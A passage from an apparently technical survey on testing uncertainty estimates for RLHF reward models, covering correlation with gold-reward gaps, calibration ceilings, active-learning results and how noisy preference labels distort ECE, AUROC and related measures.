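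Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a policy on about 20,000 prompts, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm used the margins between them. The next table shows results on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions. The first two measure the share of responses that a judge prefers to a baseline model's, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

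| Training | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Routing by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from training with the reward model alone. Routing by uncertainty added 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and about 1 on AlpacaEval, and beat random routing by 1.3 and 0.5 points respectively. The MT-Bench results are less consistent, since a policy trained with random routing of only 6.4% of pairs also scored 7.71. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and finding out would take several training runs with each kind of routing.

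## Correlating uncertainty with the gap to the gold reward

AUROC and risk–coverage curves count each wrong verdict as one error, no matter how far off the scores are. But training uses the scores themselves, so the size of an error matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example with GRPO, a common training algorithm that generates a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from each response. The example prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15, which trains the policy to avoid it, while the long one gets +1.66.

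Suppose the long response had scored 8.5. The verdict on these two responses would be just as wrong, but the good response would now get an advantage of about +0.83, and training would reinforce it. (This assumes scores of 3 and 5 for the other two responses, which fit the published figures.)

A reward model can also rank two responses correctly while its scores are badly wrong. If the responses have gold rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the model scores them 5 and 1 on the same scale, the ranking is correct but the margin is 20 times too large. A tester with gold rewards can check whether uncertainty tracks such errors by measuring whether it is higher where the gap between the model's score and the gold reward is larger.

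### Computing the correlation

The calculation has five steps:

1. Score several responses to each prompt with both the reward model and the gold reward, and record an uncertainty score for each response.
2. Subtract each prompt's mean from both sets of scores, which removes the prompt offsets.
3. Convert the reward model's scores to the gold reward's units, using a factor fitted on separate prompts.
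4. Subtract the gold reward from the reward model's score. This is the signed gap, and its size without the sign is the absolute gap.
5. Rank the responses by uncertainty and by gap, and correlate the two sets of ranks.

The result is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses. The next table adds invented uncertainty scores to the four responses from the first section, whose reward-model scores have been centred and halved.

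| Response | Reward model | Gold reward | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Uncertainty has a correlation of 0.8 with the absolute gap and −0.4 with the signed gap. A real test needs far more responses. With 1,000 independent responses, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.03.

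Centring can create false gaps when there are few responses per prompt. If a reward model overrates one response in four by 4 points and scores the rest perfectly, the centred gaps are 3, −1, −1 and −1, so three accurate scores look like underestimates. Using more responses per prompt reduces this effect. Alternatively, the tester can compare the reward model's margin between two responses with the gold margin, since any offset shared by both responses cancels. The uncertainty score must then also be the spread of the margin.

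In *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), "reward gap" appears to mean the margin between the rewards of two responses rather than the gap to the gold reward. The paper finds that aleatoric uncertainty correlates closely with this margin and epistemic uncertainty only weakly. Because the margin doesn't measure the reward model's error, these correlations don't show whether either kind of uncertainty tracks that error.

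### Absolute and signed gaps

Optimization favors high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. When the model underrates a good response, the policy may miss an improvement, but it isn't pushed toward that response. The absolute gap counts both errors equally, so a high correlation between uncertainty and the gap doesn't guarantee that an uncertainty penalty will help.

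In the table, response 3 has the highest gold reward, but the reward model underrates it and is most uncertain about it. Best-of-4 sampling would pick response 4. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from each score never ranks response 3 first, because response 4 has a higher score and a lower uncertainty. Once the multiplier exceeds 6.25, response 1 ranks first, although it is the worst of the four. This happens even though the correlation between uncertainty and the absolute gap is 0.8.

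*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls the signed gap the preference residual and uses it to derive how much true reward a policy loses when aligned to an imperfect reward model instead of the gold reward.

A signed correlation near zero isn't necessarily a failure. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely at every level of uncertainty, the signed correlation is zero even when the uncertainty score is perfect. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a case like this with three responses, drawing estimated rewards around the true ones. Policies based on the estimates alone did worse than random choice in 39% of 1,000 draws. When the policies also took the variances into account, this fell to 0.15%. This simulation used the exact variances that had generated the errors, so the result shows how much perfect uncertainty estimates can achieve, and real ensembles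 will do less well.

The signed gap is therefore most useful for high-scoring responses, where overestimates are concentrated. Across all responses, the absolute gap better tests whether an uncertainty score reflects the size of errors.

Neither correlation takes full account of where the errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty rewards in a small model that can be solved exactly. Both have a largest signed gap of 0.9, but one overrates poor responses that the initial policy rarely produces, while the other most overrates a response that is already common. Optimizing the first raises true reward from the initial policy's 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. Optimizing the second lowers true reward from the start. The first reward's worst errors would rarely appear in a sample from the initial policy, so they would barely affect a correlation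 computed on that sample.

### Gleave and Irving's test

Gleave and Irving asked whether ensemble disagreement can identify the preference pairs most worth labeling. Choosing training data this way is called active learning. They used about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries for training and 51,000 for testing. Their main reward model had 417 million parameters.

For each label, the algorithm drew 16 unlabeled pairs at random and chose one, until it had 4,096. The researchers tried three ways of choosing:

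- the pair with the lowest confidence;
- the pair on which the members' probabilities had the highest variance;
- the pair that one randomly chosen member rated highest (Thompson sampling).

None of the selection methods did significantly better than picking pairs at random, over five training runs each. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on a separate set of news summaries. Yet the models' probabilities were well calibrated. The lack of improvement over random selection was somewhat surprising, because in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar ensemble method saved labels in about three-quarters of their simulated-robot and Atari tasks.

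Gleave and Irving saw three possible explanations: the uncertainty estimates might be poor, the selection rules might use them badly, or all the pairs might be about equally informative. To test the first, they used the artificial labels described in the first section. An oracle model trained on all the human labels generated these, so they knew the true probability for each pair. They measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's, and uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities.

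The Spearman correlation between error and uncertainty was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. It rose modestly with model size. Giving each member its own random half of the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers say uncertainty explained at most 13% of the variance in error (0.36 squared). Strictly, this is the variance in the ranks of the errors, since Spearman's correlation ignores how large the errors are.

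Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained language model, so they probably shared errors, and members don't disagree where they make the same error. Fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model, which reduces the number of labels needed but also keeps the members alike. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several models separately, and extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough without separate pretraining.

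Weak uncertainty may not fully explain why active learning failed. If error and uncertainty were jointly normal after rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.36 would mean that the most uncertain of 16 pairs had an error about 0.66 standard deviations above average. That is a noticeable difference, but it produced no measurable gain. Perhaps the pairs with the largest errors were not the most useful to learn from. The researchers caution that they studied only summarization, where random selection may be unusually hard to beat.

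The test was also easier than a real one in that another trained model can probably imitate the oracle's preferences more easily than those of human raters, who disagree for reasons that no reward model represents.

### Later evidence

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection at equal labeling budgets, using newer language models, and finds random selection hard to beat. It selects pairs by the policy's uncertainty and then by reward margin, so it doesn't repeat Gleave and Irving's test. Other researchers are still pursuing the idea, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which bases its active learning on a reward model that represents a distribution over possible reward functions. *RewardUQ* doesn't show whether better uncertainty estimates improve training, because it deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning to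 judge the estimates on their own.

A more positive result comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Their method needs only one reward model. It represents each response by its embedding e, the list of numbers that enters the reward model's last layer, and measures how unfamiliar that embedding is:

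u = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The matrix M summarizes the embeddings of the training responses, and b is a constant for a given dataset. Suppose the small stabilizing term in M is set to 1 and 100 training embeddings of length 1 all point in the same direction. A new embedding of length 1 in that direction would have u ≈ 0.1b, while one at right angles to it would have u = b.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the absolute reward gap is with high probability at most u plus a constant. The bound doesn't imply a strong correlation, because a response with a high u can have a small gap. In a synthetic experiment with known gold rewards, they report that u accurately captured the gap and signalled overoptimization. But u and the gap both tend to grow as a policy moves away from the reward model's training data, so agreement over a training run is weaker evidence than a correlation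 among responses to the same prompt.

### Correlation with quality instead of error

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran a small preliminary test with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They relabeled a preference dataset with it, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels with different random seeds. They used the disagreement between these two models as the uncertainty score and correlated it with the gold score, using Pearson's correlation, which is based on values rather than ranks.

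| Responses | Correlation of disagreement with gold score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary samples from the initial policy | −0.05 |
| Samples sought out for high disagreement | −0.70 |

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality when it is high, but a weak guide to quality when it is low. They therefore doubt that penalizing it throughout training is a good idea.

The gold score measures quality, but an uncertainty penalty is supposed to correct for error. Suppose two responses are equally good, and the reward models agree on the first but disagree on the second, which they overrate. Disagreement would identify the error perfectly and have no correlation with quality. The −0.05 correlation is therefore compatible with uncertainty that tracks error well or not at all. A score that only detected bad writing would also correlate strongly with quality, even if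 the reward models already scored bad writing correctly.

The −0.70 correlation is somewhat more informative about error. The first reward model gave similar scores to both sets of responses, so low gold scores in the second set imply large overestimates. But part of the correlation may come from how the quantity is defined. The paper uses the same symbol for the disagreement and for the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's. If the −0.70 refers to that difference, a low score from the second model raises it directly. Because the second model was trained to imitate the gold reward, low gold scores would then tend to go with high values of the difference.

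Two reward models also give a very rough estimate of disagreement. The formula that gave a relative error of 71% for the variance of a five-member ensemble gives 141% for two members. This noise alone would weaken any correlation among ordinary responses, whose true levels of uncertainty may differ little.

### Why perfect uncertainty gives a modest correlation

Even perfect uncertainty scores don't correlate perfectly with error, because a very uncertain prediction can be right by luck. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) made this point about predictions in chemistry, where researchers have studied the problem in more detail than they have for reward models.

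A simple model gives the highest correlation to expect. Suppose each gap comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and exactly the standard deviation that the reward model states, here called the spread. Then

gap = spread × z

where z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Taking logarithms of the absolute values turns the product into a sum:

log |gap| = log spread + log |z|

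The two terms on the right are independent. Let s be the standard deviation of log spread across responses. The variance of log |z| is π²/8, or about 1.23, so the variance of log |gap| is s² + π²/8. The covariance of log spread with log |gap| is s², because luck contributes nothing to it. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = s² / (s√(s² + π²/8)) = s / √(s² + π²/8)

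The standard deviation of log |z| is about 1.11, which corresponds to a factor of three. Chance therefore often makes a gap three times larger or smaller than its typical size, so the correlation is high only if the spreads vary by much more than that. In the next table, the third column comes from the formula, and the fourth is the corresponding Spearman correlation, computed numerically for log-normally distributed spreads.

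| s | Ratio of a high spread to a low one (one standard deviation above and below the mean of log spread) | Correlation of logarithms | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.4 can thus come from perfect uncertainty estimates. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) found the same effect by simulation. When the predicted spreads were correct and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which they consider realistic for chemical data, the Spearman correlation was only 0.31. They also show that researchers interpret such correlations differently. One group took values between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of a useful proxy for error, while another got 0.52 and warned against relying on the ranking.

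The formula doesn't apply to Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36, because it treats each error as a single noisy draw. They measured the distance between two known probability distributions, so the luck of an individual label had no effect on their error. Chance still plays some role, because members that disagree can have an accurate average. If two members give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their average is 0.5, and the error is zero if the oracle also gives 0.5. A correlation of 1 was therefore out of reach, but the values in the table don't show how high it could have been.

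### Comparing the correlation with its ceiling

A tester can estimate the ceiling for a particular test by simulation, without assuming that the spreads are log-normal. The tester draws an artificial gap from each stated spread and computes the Spearman correlation. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the average and range of correlations to expect if the spreads are correct. Rasmussen and colleagues did this for several predictors of molecular properties.

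| Predictor and source of uncertainty | Observed correlation | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, disagreement among trees | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Graph network, distance from training data in the last layer | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Graph network, distance from training data in an earlier layer | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Evidential network, which predicts its own uncertainty | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The evidential network has the highest correlation but falls furthest short of its simulated ceiling, because it greatly overstates its larger uncertainties. The correlation in the third row can exceed its ceiling because the ceiling depends on the stated spreads, which varied less than the real errors in that case. When the researchers refitted the spreads to vary more, the ceiling rose to 0.24, while the observed correlation stayed at 0.23.

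Rescaling the uncertainty scores doesn't change the observed correlation because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that the measure separates how informative uncertainty is from how large it is. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* notes that ranks are enough for some purposes, such as choosing which examples to label. A penalty also needs the right scale because it subtracts an actual amount from the reward. The ceiling depends on scale too, so the tester must convert an uncertainty score in arbitrary units into an expected gap size before computing it.

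The ceiling also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, examined nine chemical datasets and found errors more dispersed than a normal distribution would produce. He recommends repeating the simulation with a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with six degrees of freedom. In the formula above, this lowers the ceiling from 0.41 to 0.40 for s = 0.5, and from 0.67 to 0.65 for s = 1. These shifts are smaller than the standard error of a test with 1,000 responses, but they could matter in a much larger test. Pernot advises against using the correlation alone to compare or validate methods.

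### Plotting the gap by uncertainty group

Averaging over groups of responses removes most of the chance variation. The tester sorts responses into groups by stated spread, then compares the typical spread in each group with the root mean squared gap. If the spreads are correct, the two are equal. Rasmussen and colleagues found a plot of this comparison by far the most informative of the checks they tried. The next table shows an invented test with 200 responses in each group.

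| Group | Stated spread | Root mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

If the gaps were normally distributed, the correlation between log spread and log absolute gap would be about 0.17, against a ceiling of 0.41. The score does contain information despite this low correlation, since the mean squared gap is nearly three times as large in the last group as in the first. But it exaggerates the differences between groups, with spreads that are too small in the first and too large in the last.

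A straight line fitted to the table gives a corrected spread of 0.53 + 0.40 × the stated one. The corrected spreads run from 0.69 to 1.21 and match the gaps closely. They also vary much less, which lowers the ceiling to 0.17. The observed correlation now reaches the ceiling, although the ranking of the responses is unchanged. Reaching the ceiling therefore shows that the spreads have the right scale, but they may still vary too little to be of much use. The tester should fit the correction on separate data.

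Some papers summarize the plot as the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), the average relative mismatch over the groups, but they define the mismatch differently. Pernot compares the spread with the root mean squared gap, which gives 0.29 for the table above. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* compares their squares, which gives 0.69. Like ECE, ENCE depends on the number of groups and isn't zero on average even for a perfectly calibrated uncertainty score.

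A tester can also plot a confidence curve, the counterpart of a risk–coverage curve for gaps. It shows the mean absolute gap on the remaining responses as the tester removes the most uncertain ones. A single point on the curve, such as the mean absolute gap on the most confident half of the responses, can serve as a summary. This figure improves when the reward model becomes more accurate, even if its uncertainty is useless, so the tester needs to report the mean absolute gap on all responses with it. Testers often compare the curve with an "oracle" that removes the responses with the largest gaps first. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (2022) rejects this comparison for uncertainties that describe a spread, and recommends a curve simulated from the stated spreads instead.

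None of these averages shows the direction of the errors, so the tester should also plot the mean signed gap for each group. An uncertainty penalty moves the scores of the most uncertain responses in the right direction if the reward model overrates them on average, but adds to the error if the model underrates them.

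## How wrong reference labels distort each measure

The running example has so far assumed that its reference labels are correct. A wrong label makes a correct verdict count as an error, or an error count as correct. The flip rate f is the probability that a reference label is wrong. In the simplest case, flips are random, meaning that f is the same for every pair, whatever the reward model's verdict or uncertainty score.

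### Random flips in the running example

Suppose f is 0.1. Of the 90 wrong verdicts at confidence 0.55, 81 still count as wrong on average. But 11 of the 110 correct verdicts now count as wrong too, so the test records 92 errors. In general, recorded errors are the true errors with a correct label plus the correct verdicts with a flipped one:

recorded error rate = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f = f + (1 − 2f)e

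where e is the true error rate.

| Confidence | True errors | Recorded errors | True accuracy | Recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 90 | 92 | 55% | 54% |
| 0.65 | 80 | 84 | 60% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 60 | 68 | 70% | 66% |
| 0.85 | 45 | 56 | 77.5% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 25 | 40 | 87.5% | 80% |
| All | 300 | 340 | 70% | 66% |

The distortion is greatest in the most confident group, because nearly all of its verdicts are correct and a flip can only turn a correct verdict into an apparent error. ECE therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.09, and the whole increase looks like overconfidence. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model with these five confidence levels would get an ECE of 0.05 on the noisy labels, and rescaling its margins to fit them would make it underconfident. But if a model gives a confidence of 0.80 to verdicts that are right 87.5% of the time, 10% flips hide its underconfidence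 and make it look perfectly calibrated.

Wrong reference labels distort the Brier score and log loss more than one might expect. The next table compares the running example with the constant model, which gives every verdict a confidence of 0.70.

| Model and score | True labels | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, Brier | 0.1995 | 0.2261 |
| Constant 0.70, Brier | 0.2100 | 0.2260 |
| Running example, log loss | 0.591 | 0.666 |
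| Constant 0.70, log loss | 0.611 | 0.645 |

The running example's advantage disappears on the Brier score and reverses on log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. The label flips have added 15 such errors at confidence 0.95.

Selective risk is an error rate, so it follows the same formula. At 20% coverage, the measured risk rises from 12.5% to 20%. It can't fall below 10% at any cutoff, even if every accepted verdict is correct. This makes a guarantee based on an upper confidence bound very cautious. With true labels and a target risk of 25%, the running example could reach 60% coverage. With 10% of labels flipped, it can reach only 20% coverage, where the true risk is half the target.

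### AUROC when errors are rare

AUROC compares a random recorded error with a random recorded correct verdict, and either may be mislabeled. Let a be the share of recorded errors that are really correct, and b the share of recorded correct verdicts that are really errors. There are four cases:

| The recorded error is really | The recorded correct verdict is really | Share of comparisons | Probability that the recorded error has higher uncertainty |
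|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | AUROC |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| correct | correct | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| correct | wrong | ab | 1 − AUROC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(AUROC − 0.5)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this formula, which holds even if wrong and correct verdicts have different flip rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) derives the same relation from a more general theorem.

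In the running example, 70 of the 340 verdicts recorded as errors are really correct, so a is 0.206. 30 of the 660 verdicts recorded as correct are really errors, so b is 0.045. These wrong labels shrink AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a quarter, so AUROC falls from 0.657 to 0.618.

The loss is much larger when errors are rare, because wrong labels then make up a larger share of the recorded errors. The next table shows what a test would measure if the true AUROC were 0.80 and 10% of labels were flipped.

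| True error rate | a | b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.740 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.725 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.646 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.595 |

At a 10% error rate, half of the recorded errors are just bad labels, and no uncertainty score should detect those.

For a fixed set of verdicts, a and b are the same for every uncertainty score, so random flips don't change the expected ranking of the scores, but they do shrink the differences between them. In the 10% row, a true difference of 0.04 between two scores becomes 0.02, and detecting it takes about four times as many pairs.

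Wrong reference labels can reverse the ranking of two reward models. A model with a 10% error rate and a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.646, while a model with a 30% error rate and a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of 0.650.

### Two published accounts of random noise

Two studies of uncertainty in language models describe the effect of random label noise differently. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the measured value as AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p, where p is the flip rate. Its appendix weights the four cases by (1 − p)², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and p². This amounts to setting both a and b equal to p, which is correct only if half of the verdicts are wrong. The appendix states that it assumes class balance, but the main text gives the formula without that caveat.

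The difference is small in the running example, where their formula gives 0.626 instead of 0.618, but large for accurate models. Several of the language models that Ielanskyi and colleagues tested answered about 94% of questions correctly on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. With a 6% error rate and 5% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.66, while their formula predicts 0.77.

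Santilli and colleagues write in their main text that independent label errors leave AUROC "noisy but unbiased", but they add that scores may regress toward 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. In their appendix, they explain more clearly that the measured AUROC is biased toward 0.5 while the expected ranking of methods stays the same. Their sum over the four cases simplifies to the general formula above. "Unbiased" is therefore accurate for the ranking of uncertainty scores on one set of verdicts, but not for the AUROC itself.

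### How often preference labels are wrong

Few datasets come with a known flip rate, but several report how often two judgements of the same pair agree. If each judgement independently had probability f of being wrong, the two would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

agreement = (1 − f)² + f²

An agreement of 80% then implies a flip rate of about 11%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 preference pairs about legal questions, had humans check 5% of its pairs without seeing each other's answers. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, compared human and AI annotators on 300 prompts.

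| Source | Judgements compared | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person, three days apart | 68% | 20% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Two humans | about 80% | about 11% |
| *TaP* | Two humans | nearly 80% | about 11% |
| *TaP* | Two AI annotators | over 90% | under 6% |

The last column is only a rough guide. The 68% comes from 75 comparisons, so sampling error alone could put the implied flip rate anywhere from about 12% to 31%. The high agreement between AI annotators may also come from shared errors, which the formula doesn't account for.

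*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked directly for wrong labels in the test set of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. It flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as an AI auditor, confirmed 191 label errors among them. The auditor found fault with flagged items 31.5% of the time and with random ones 18.4% of the time. But three AI auditors from different companies agreed with each other on only 60% to 68% of pairs. Requiring two of the three to confirm an error cut the count from 191 to 118, and requiring all three cut it to 38. The audit therefore doesn't establish a flip rate even to within a factor of two.

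*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses the pattern of many models' answers to find suspicious labels. 81% of the flagged items were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

Labels can also be fairly stable when the judge changes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) rebuilt its preference pairs from the annotations of other AI judges. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in only 1.2%. This suggests that the labels depend little on the choice of judge, though all the judges could be making the same mistakes.

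A flip rate of 10% is therefore plausible for human preference data, and some datasets are probably worse.

### Flips on hard pairs

Preference data often violate the assumption that labels flip at random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) analyzes public preference datasets and argues that noise typically depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Reward models also tend to be uncertain about these prompts, so an uncertainty score can seem to detect the reward model's errors when it is detecting bad labels.

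Suppose a test has 500 easy pairs and 500 hard ones, and the reward model is wrong on 20% of each. An uncertainty score that is high on every hard pair and low on every easy one has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose 30% of the labels on hard pairs are wrong and all the labels on easy pairs are right. The test records 190 errors on the hard pairs and 100 on the easy ones, and the useless score gets an AUROC of 0.61.

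A second score might be unrelated to difficulty and have a true AUROC of 0.65. With the same labels, its measured AUROC would be only 0.58, so the tester would pick the wrong score. Testing more pairs would not reduce this bias.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of label flips that depend on the item, the true ordering of items by probability stays the same under the noise, so maximizing AUROC on noisy labels still leads to the right ranking. The result applies to the best possible score and doesn't guarantee that the better of two imperfect scores will have the higher AUROC on noisy labels.

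A reward model can also share errors with the reference labels, especially if the same raters supplied its training data. The test then counts those errors as correct verdicts, and if the model is confident in them, AUROC comes out too high. Land found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, while comparable models agreed with 38%. Land considers the higher agreement consistent with test data leaking into training or with excessive tuning to the benchmark.

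### Shared length bias

Length is the best-documented example of a bias that affects labels and uncertainty scores together. Santilli and colleagues studied it in question answering, using answers from four language models with 7 billion parameters on four datasets. They computed eight uncertainty scores and used seven measures to decide whether each answer was correct. Some measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, others compare numerical representations of the two texts, and others use a language model as the judge.

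The choice of correctness measure changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores. Answer length, which the researchers included as a baseline uncertainty score, showed the problem most clearly. It did about as well as serious methods when word overlap or text similarity determined correctness, but came last when language models judged correctness.

One common uncertainty score is based on the probability of the whole answer. Each additional word lowers this probability, so long answers look uncertain. Some overlap measures also penalize extra words, even when the answer is right. Long correct answers then tend to have both high uncertainty and a "wrong" label, which raises the measured AUROC even though the score is no better at detecting errors.

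To find out which measures to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed most closely with the human labels, and the researchers recommend using them if the tester first validates them against human labels on the task being tested. They also warn against using the same language model to judge correctness and to produce the uncertainty score, because the errors in the two would probably be related.

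Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much this can inflate a favored method's results. They compared 14 uncertainty scores, first measuring correctness by the average over many language-model judges and then by whichever measure suited each score best. The table shows how often four of the scores ranked in the top three.

| Uncertainty score | Average over judges | Most favorable measure |
|---|---|---|
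| Lowest probability of any token in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (average improbability per token) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Predictive entropy (spread over sampled answers) | 0% | 18.8% |

Thirteen of the 14 scores improved. Some of the disagreement between correctness measures came from software. A standard implementation of two overlap measures returns zero when an answer is shorter than two or four words, depending on the measure. Most of the reference answers had only one or two words, so a perfect short answer counted as wrong.

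These experiments did not involve reward models, but preference data can easily have the same problem. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping a share of the labels at random. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preferences, the correlation between reward and response length was 0.39, versus 0.16 with clean labels. If the raters or judges in a test also favor long responses, some of the reward model's length errors will count as correct. Ordinary accuracy checks barely detect label errors, since swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

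A quick check is to compute the AUROC of response length, or of the difference in length between the two responses. If that AUROC is close to or above the proposed uncertainty score's, the tester should compare the scores again among pairs of similar length.

### Rater disagreement and the truth

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated to its raters and still be wrong about which answer is correct. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a fluent answer with a false claim to a correct but awkward one. A reward model that gives the false answer a 0.70 probability of being preferred has no calibration error on such pairs, yet it ranks the false answer higher every time. Detecting this error requires reference labels from a different kind of source, such as a fact-checker with time and sources.

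When raters disagree as a matter of taste, the minority's labels are not mistakes. If 60% of raters prefer response A, an ideal reward model gives A a probability of 0.6. Correcting for the other 40% of labels as if they were flipped would make that model look underconfident.

So the right ECE for the running example depends on why 10% of the labels are contrary. If those labels are mistakes, the ECE is 0.05. If they come from a minority of raters with different tastes, and the reward model is supposed to predict the next rater's choice, the recorded 0.09 is correct.

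Raters can disagree because one made a mistake or because their tastes differ, and agreement rates don't separate the two. Asking the same person twice removes the differences between people, but someone who barely prefers A may still choose B the next time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found slight preferences too inconsistent, so it tested models only on pairs where the rater had found one response much better. This gives cleaner labels but removes many close calls, so results will probably look better than they would on ordinary pairs.

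### Noise in the gold reward

A gold reward usually comes from another model, so it has its own error. Suppose one member of a three-model ensemble scores a response 1 point too high, another scores it correctly, and the third scores it 1 point too low. If the gold reward is 2 points too low, their errors measured against it are +3, +2 and +1. The members' disagreement is the same, but they now seem to share an overestimate of 2 points.

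Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if the gold reward's error averages zero, has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors, it adds τ² to the variance of every member's measured error and to the covariance of every pair of members. An error shared by all members would produce the same pattern, so a tester with one noisy gold reward can't tell the two apart and may attribute the reference's errors to the ensemble.

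A second gold reward can solve this problem if its errors are independent of the first one's. Let g be the true reward gap, and let h₁ and h₂ be the errors of the two references. The two measured gaps are g − h₁ and g − h₂. Their product is

(g − h₁)(g − h₂) = g² − gh₁ − gh₂ + h₁h₂

If the three errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms also average zero, leaving g². Squaring a single measured gap would give g² + τ² on average.

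Afrin and Shihab checked this by simulation with 200,000 responses and a true variance of 0.625 for the error of the ensemble's average score.

| Variance of each reference's error | Estimate from one reference | Estimate from two references |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

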